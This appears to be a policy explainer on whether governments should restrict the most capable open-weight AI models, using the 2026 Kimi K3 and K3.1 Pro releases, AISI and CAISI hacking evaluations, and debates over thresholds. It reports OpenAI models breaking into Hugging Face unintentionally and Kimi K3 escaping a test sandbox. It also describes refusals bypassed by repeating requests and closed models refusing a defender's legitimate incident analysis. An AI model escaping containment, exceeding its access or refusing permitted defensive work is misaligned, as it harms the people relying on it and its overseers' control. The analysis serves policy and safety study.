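# Restricting the Most Capable Open-Weight AI Models: Policy Options and What an Allied Coalition Would Need

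## What open-weight models are and why a release cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its trained parameters online for anyone to download. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies and are months behind the best American systems. Some can now carry out large parts of a simulated cyberattack without human help. Governments, especially the US government, have therefore begun to ask whether they should limit what developers may publish, and whether a limit would achieve anything if a company in another country can publish an equally capable model.

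Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts as the model processes vast amounts of text, until the model predicts text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them effectively has the model. Inference means running the model to produce answers. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or add a skill. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

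Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are closed models. Their weights stay on private servers, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface (API). "Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open-source", which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that include the training data and code. Hardly any leading model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe. The distinction matters little for questions of control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

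### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one time. For the first eleven days, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services, so it was in effect a closed model. On 27 July, the company uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output. The licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

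Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 at a 40% lower cost. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity.

The headline went too far, although K3 was the strongest model anyone had offered for download. Moonshot itself conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and the commentator Zvi objected in *On Kimi K3* that a single leaderboard could not support such a conclusion. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a wide gap in hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)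 reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such work, had averaged only step 11.

### What happens after publication

The files spread at once, as hosting companies load them onto their own machines and individuals keep private copies. At 1.56 terabytes, they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Moonshot has good reason to want the files to spread. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that opening its weights lets a company short of chips draw on computing capacity that other firms have paid for.

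The developer of a closed model can screen requests with classifiers (programs that flag signs of misuse), ban accounts, fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it, and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of these measures require control over access, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, and a developer permanently gives up that control by publishing the weights. Moonshot, for example, cannot see what people do with copies of K3 on their own machines or know how many such copies exist.

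The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often undo this training with some fine-tuning. AISI's testers did not need fine-tuning when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, because it complied after they repeated the request a few times. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in the joint British and American tests.

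A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous skill out before release. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The effect was modest. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the released version scored 81% on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The released version still got more than twice K3's score of 33.3%, and nothing prevents a downloader from training it on the material Moonshot left out.

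If a government then decides that the release was a mistake, it can forbid domestic firms to host the model and, if it has jurisdiction over Hugging Face, order the company to delete the page. Those steps would have some effect, since few people own the hardware to run 2.8 trillion parameters, but they would not remove the copies on private drives or in foreign data centres. Moonshot could do little to help, because releasing a corrected version would not stop the old one from working. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes this as the absence of a "kill switch". Some users see the same permanence as an advantage, because a business that builds on downloaded weights need not worry that the supplier will change or retire them.

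Clark observes in *Import AI 465* that most thinking about AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose platforms a government can act on. A release like K3 breaks that assumption. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the point holds whoever makes it. Any control has to come before the upload. K3 was uploaded eleven days after it was announced, and the British and American institutes published their assessment on the seventh day. For K3.1 Pro, the gap was twelve days.

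### Who makes the leading models, and how far behind they are

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest open-weight model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more training. Moonshot put it on sale on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it cost a third less than K3 at launch and scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Its main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

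Companies in other countries also publish weights. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which outscored the other American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks Amazon reported. The comparison also includes open-weight models from Meta, the American startup Thinking Machines and France's Mistral, which rank some way below Ergo.

To measure how far an open-weight model trails the frontier, testers usually look for an earlier closed model that reached the same score. The lag is the time between the two releases. AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only hacking skills. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and the exploitation of websites. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that called for ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four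 months before it. On the longer simulated network attacks, one of which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network attacks as the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks had no defenders. The testers also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

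AISI's newest measurement is *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the level of skill available to anyone has risen.

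The same model looks much closer to the best closed models when measured on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index built for comparing models over time and found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed model on the day its weights were released. K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175. An open-weight model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days.

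Moonshot's decision to hold back hacking material may partly explain why one model is two months behind on one measure and five on another. Another reason is probably that open-weight models do best on well-known public tests, as Amazon's launch figures suggest. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon picked those tasks, and Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on them, so Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro deserves some suspicion. But every open-weight model in the comparison, including Ergo, lost ground to Opus 5.5.

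Other estimates fall on both sides of AISI's range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier on a combined measure of abilities. AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months itself from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. After K3's launch, *Kimi K3* in the newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months, while Zvi guessed six. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for dangerous skills, though the lag may be shorter for everyday coding. All of these estimates are based on public release dates, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores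 earlier with private models.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, their developers can monitor its use, and security teams can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the skill without the developer monitoring them.

### Three kinds of restriction

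Public argument about "banning open models" tends to run together three proposals that would catch quite different things.

A ban on all open weights would forbid publishing any model's weights, regardless of its capability or developer. Hedlin thinks American policymakers might find this tempting but argues against it, partly because it would leave the global market to China. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

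A ban on Chinese models depends on the developer's nationality. According to Axios reporting quoted by Interconnects, American officials have considered several steps toward such a ban. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Such rules can also cover closed Chinese services, but they do not restrict an equally capable American release.

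A targeted restriction covers only open-weight models above a stated level of capability, computing power or risk, wherever the developer is based. The table assumes a threshold just below K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Ban on all open weights | Ban on Chinese models | Targeted restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An American open-weight model as capable as K3.1 Pro | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
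| A small Chinese open-weight model that runs on a laptop | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A Chinese model available only through an API | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

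## What restricting the most capable models would gain and cost

Supporters of a targeted restriction hope to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. The evidence on these dangers is uneven. Government institutes have repeatedly tested Chinese open-weight models for hacking but have published far less about biology. The best-documented case of loss of control so far involved closed American models.

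### Cyberattack

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in web applications, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, against 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a collection of puzzles from hacking competitions, it scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. A ban on Chinese models would not have covered gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI that scored higher than K2 Thinking on Cybench, at 49.5%.

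By July 2026 the testers were using harder material, and they tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model starts with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the last stage, while the American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

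The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. Those safeguards are on when a criminal uses the models through an OpenAI or Anthropic account, but anyone who downloads K3 can use all of its capabilities. For criminals, the American models' practical advantage over K3 is therefore smaller than the difference in test scores.

The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real targets.

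K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, did better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on Doing Life, a simulated small corporate network, in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

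No one was defending these networks, and AISI warns that the results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. They do suggest that K3.1 Pro could break into a small, badly defended one. A success costs $42, so an attacker with a long list of such targets can tolerate many failures.

A restriction adopted now would affect only the skill that future open-weight models add, because GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro are already on private drives. Some attackers will also find ways around the safeguards of closed models. The reduction in danger could still be large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed AISI's Zero Energy network, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027.

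### Biological weapons

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts on several tasks in biology and chemistry. This does not by itself show that a novice with a model could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about the imbalance between attack and defence. In a July post for Anthropic, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He says testing should settle whether this worry is justified.

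The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about biological attacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and that anthrax, ricin and botulinum do not scale to mass killing. Those attackers did not have expert help on call, however, so the record is weaker evidence about attackers who do.

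Outsiders know very little about the biological capabilities of the Chinese models. The joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them. Results for just nine were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and many of the 857 models were probably too weak to need any. Still, a government that wanted to know whether the next Kimi could help a bioterrorist would have to run its own tests, and under current practice it might get the weights on the same day as everyone else.

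### Loss of control

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one the company called "even more capable", broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Both models were nominally under OpenAI's control at the time.

The evidence from open-weight models is weaker. According to Frontier Security, Kimi K3 exploited a misconfiguration in a British test sandbox and reached the internet, which the testers had meant to prevent. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no harm. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so its details may be inaccurate.

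Open weights would make an incident like OpenAI's harder to end. OpenAI could identify the intruder as its own and shut it down, whereas nobody can shut down every copy of K3. But Alexander points out that nobody, including the closed laboratories, yet knows how to align AI reliably, and that dangerous behaviour would probably appear in closed models about six months earlier. For now, loss of control is a reason to worry about all of the strongest models, open or closed, and only a modest reason to single out the open ones.

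### What users would lose

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than any other country's, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on Guangming Online. Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model, because one hosting company can download it once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same small model every day.

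The figure also includes models of every size. CAISI found that K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model of late 2025, had a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A restriction on only the most capable models might therefore leave most downloads unaffected, but it would cover more of them if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models improved past it.

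The most obvious loss would be access to cheaper models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American companies increasingly choose Chinese open models because they are cheaper and nearly as good. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

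Open-weight models do not always save money, however. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 cheaper than other models of similar capability. In the same 2026 evaluation, V4 did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, so customers who rely on the developer's figures may overestimate what the model can do.

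Restricting the most capable open-weight models would also leave fewer suppliers at the top of the market. Axios reports that a ban on leading Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. A targeted restriction would affect the market for routine work less, because older open-weight models would remain available. But customers with the hardest tasks would have fewer alternatives if a closed supplier raised its prices.

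Some research requires a model's weights, because outside researchers cannot examine the internals of a model that is available only through an API. AISI's Model Transparency team needs weights for part of its work. Researchers could still study older releases, though findings about a weaker model may not carry over to a stronger one. A government could negotiate private access to restricted models for its own institute, but most universities could not.

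Users would lose some control as well. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to the developer, and no supplier or foreign government can cut off its access. The risk of being cut off has become more pressing. Martin reports that in June the US government used its export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. In December Anthropic announced that it would no longer let anyone use Claude to research how to defeat encryption. There may be good reasons for both steps, but neither would restrict a foreign security team running its own copy of K3.1 Pro.

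### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The most cited example of the benefits comes from the same July intrusion into Hugging Face. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the security team wanted AI models to read.

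Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models through their APIs. This meant submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says the company did not name the American model that failed. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems.

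Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but its account is specific, and the company says it is not arguing against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly that limits on American models made the country less competitive, and wrote that K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

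The episode is good evidence against banning all open weights. It is weaker evidence against a targeted restriction, because GLM-5.2 is much less capable than K3.1 Pro and would remain available under a threshold set near the top. GLM-5.2 was also much less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, but it was good enough for the team's work. Having a model that wouldn't refuse its requests mattered more to the team than having the most capable one. Closed developers could partly meet that need by giving vetted security teams access with fewer safeguards, although the June order on Mythos shows how foreign teams could be excluded.

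### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In response to the White House's interest in restricting Chinese models, 25 companies signed an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. They argue that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many teams look for flaws. They concede that developers lose control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

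The signatories' main security argument is that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. They compare open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison works for flaws in the model itself, such as a hidden tendency to write insecure code, but less well for misuse. A repair to open-source software makes everyone who installs it safer, but an attacker whose model writes good exploits has no reason to install a repair.

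The letter never mentions China, although proposals to restrict Chinese models prompted it. Its signatories oppose banning open weights and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not discuss a rule limited to the few most capable models, so a company could sign it and still support such a rule.

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In the July post, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

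This argument is right about criminals who can run the model themselves, but a government might have other reasons for such a ban, such as fear of hidden flaws in software that American companies depend on. The argument also does not settle whether governments should prevent the release in the first place, which is what a targeted restriction is meant to do.

Amodei's position on that question is closer to a restriction than the denial suggests. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, and mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei does not say in the post what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. The natural reading is that it stays closed until its developer fixes it, since the test would achieve little if the developer could publish it anyway. Alexander finds the statement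 ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and support for models without dangerous capabilities would then exclude the best open-weight models.

Amodei says testing should decide whether open models really are riskier, which leaves open developers a way to avoid restrictions. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and he thinks a shared fear of biological weapons might make that possible.

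### Who stands to profit

Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition." This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from rivals.

There is some evidence for it. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, and adds that both companies face price pressure from those models. OpenAI had signed the letter, and its spokesperson said in Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness." Amodei's post says that protecting American companies from competition has never been the goal. Both statements are compatible with lobbying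 for narrower measures, and Anthropic openly supports several that would hurt Chinese developers.

The other side has just as much money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and would lose sales under the export controls that Amodei favours. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google also develops its own open models, Gemma. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models they did not have to train. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questions whether the support is genuine. These financial interests don't show which side is right, but they are a good reason to give more weight to AISI's measurements than to either side's assurances, and to prefer a rule that would also bind an American open-weight model or a closed one.

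Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has made a different economic claim, that open weights discourage investment. A laboratory has to recover the high cost of training from its customers, who would pay less if they could soon download a model almost as good.

The letter's signatories expect the opposite, because competition pushes companies to innovate. They include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, whose business is investment, although such firms also back startups that want cheap models. Closed developers can still charge a premium during the months before an open-weight model catches up, and for longer on the hard tasks where open models lag most. Ball's worry is plausible for a laboratory with a short lead. But a cheap, harmless model undercuts a closed laboratory as effectively as a dangerous one, so his argument gives no reason to restrict only models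 with dangerous capabilities. Anyone who thinks the frontier is already advancing too fast might also welcome slightly less investment in it.

### Whether to wait for a first serious incident

Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable but opposes putting political effort into banning them now. Alexander argues that voters and politicians resent the cost of preparing for a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a first small one. On this view, campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first incident would be too late, as with takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but a government would act long before the internet collapsed, so Alexander does not think it justifies the same early push.

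Biological weapons are the hard case for this argument. Alexander answers that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so an attack that kills two people instead of one would give the warning. Alexander also raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. Alexander thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become easier, and that hacking alone will alarm governments enough.

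A further objection is that a release is permanent. Alexander's theory assumes that a government can contain the problem once it is frightened enough to act. A ban after an incident would stop the next model, but the model that caused the incident would remain in circulation, along with every other model released before the ban. This may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, and their own tools keep improving. It is much worse for biology, because human immune systems cannot be updated like software. If Amodei is right that building a defence would take years, a dangerous model would stay dangerous for all of that time.

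It may also be hard to tell whether an incident is a warning about open-weight models. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed. The answer came only because OpenAI recognised its own models, and a criminal gang running K3.1 Pro on rented machines would not disclose which model it had used.

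The events of July 2026 were a small test of Alexander's prediction and did not support it very well. An autonomous AI attack on a well-known company and the release of K3 came within the same month. The White House considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models, then backed off for the time being after pushback from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The damage was limited and the attacking models were closed, so a worse attack with an open-weight model might well produce a different result, though the same companies would still argue against a ban.

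Governments could also prepare without banning anything yet. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so governments have time to write a test and decide what result would be unacceptable. Alexander does not object to otherwise good policies that happen to burden open weights, and Amodei's mandatory testing could be one of them. AISI's current testing would come too late, since it published its hacking results for K3.1 Pro 34 days after Moonshot released the weights.

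## Which models a rule would cover and who could stop their release

Moonshot had no duty to wait for AISI's results on K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, so AISI published them after the release. A government that wanted to impose such a duty would have to define which models it covers, using criteria that can be applied before release, when the developer may be the only party that knows much about the model. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, performance on tests and the developer's nationality.

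### Training compute and parameter count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only a small part of the network for each token.

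Training a hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 36 trillion tokens would take 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Another developer could use the same compute to train a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 9 trillion tokens.

| Hypothetical model | Training compute | EU line (10^25 FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP line | 2-trillion-parameter line |
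|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Above |
| 200 billion parameters, all active | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Below |

A threshold of 10^26 operations could miss the strongest open-weight models. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, but American rules have tended to use 10^26, including the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. By the same formula, K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training and the American one after about 160 trillion.

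The big practical advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a startup far below the threshold can ignore the rule. But outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure, and compute is only loosely related to danger. A developer that distils a stronger model can get similar capabilities with less compute. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro, with and without the hacking material, must have used broadly similar amounts of compute, yet the version without it did worse on Moonshot's exploit test.

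Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, so a parameter line is easier to check. It is also easier to avoid, as the second hypothetical model shows. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and it treats size as a rough proxy for capability. Size is a very poor guide to some harms. The 2023 order's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model started at around 10 billion parameters, but people make sexual abuse images with much smaller image generators. A parameter line would also not separate K3 from K3.1 Pro, which is the same size but far better at hacking.

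### Tested capability and nationality

A threshold based on tests measures the danger itself, or something close to it. The US government has chosen this approach for its voluntary reviews. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified set of cyber benchmarks. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but it also means a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered.

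A rule for open-weight models needs a threshold set at a fixed level of dangerous skill, which the regulator raises only when defences have improved. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would define "Frontier-class" models by benchmark scores and update the thresholds regularly as AI improves. That makes sense for finding the newest dangers, which appear first in closed models, but it works poorly for open-weight models because they trail the frontier by several months. K3.1 Pro reached the hacking skill of Claude Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If the threshold had risen in the meantime, K3.1 Pro could have fallen below it while being just as useful to a criminal as a model that was above it in June.

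Test scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Testers who give up when DeepSeek V4-Pro first refuses a task will underestimate what the model can do. Testing every model properly would be slow and expensive, so the most practical rule would probably use a compute threshold to select models for testing and a capability threshold to determine which of those to restrict.

Regulators could apply a rule based on nationality without testing any models. Nationality also tracks capability fairly well currently, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. But a single American release could change this, and a rule restricting only Chinese models would not cover it. Nationality is also hard to assign when one developer builds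 on another's weights. Lawfare noted that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model in June based on Alibaba's Qwen. A rule would need a way to classify that model as Brazilian or Chinese.

A country-of-origin rule addresses a different problem, distrust of the supplier. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones, and that several write less secure code for certain users. These findings are reasons to keep a model out of a government network, but they have little to do with whether a gang could use the model to attack one.

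### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. An open-weight model exactly as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro would have had a high marginal risk in early 2026 but would have a low one today, because anyone can already get that level of skill.

The idea shaped the US government's first full study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in July 2024. NTIA compared open weights with closed models and other existing technology, and asked what extra risks and benefits came from publishing weights. It considered restricting weights, monitoring them and promoting openness. The study's section on restrictions, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warns that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not adopt similar restrictions.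 NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones.

The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule applied similar reasoning. It added a category, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to most countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a spy gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

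*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-weight development outside the controls. The exemption also meant that a company might have needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign customer, but not to release them to everyone in the world. Companies were unlikely to give away their best models just to avoid applying for a licence, so this gap probably mattered little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

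Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single decision achieves, but it can mislead a regulator over a series of decisions. GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro were each better at hacking than the one before. A regulator that compared each new model only with its predecessor might approve all three because each improvement looks tolerable, and a few such approvals could take the public from a harmless model to a very dangerous one. The alternative is a fixed limit that ignores what is already available. This limit would sometimes block a model no more dangerous than one already on Hugging Face, which would hurt its developer with almost no benefit to anyone else. It is still safer as long as no downloadable model exceeds it. Once one does, the regulator would need to justify blocking others that are no more dangerous.

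### How a test before release might work

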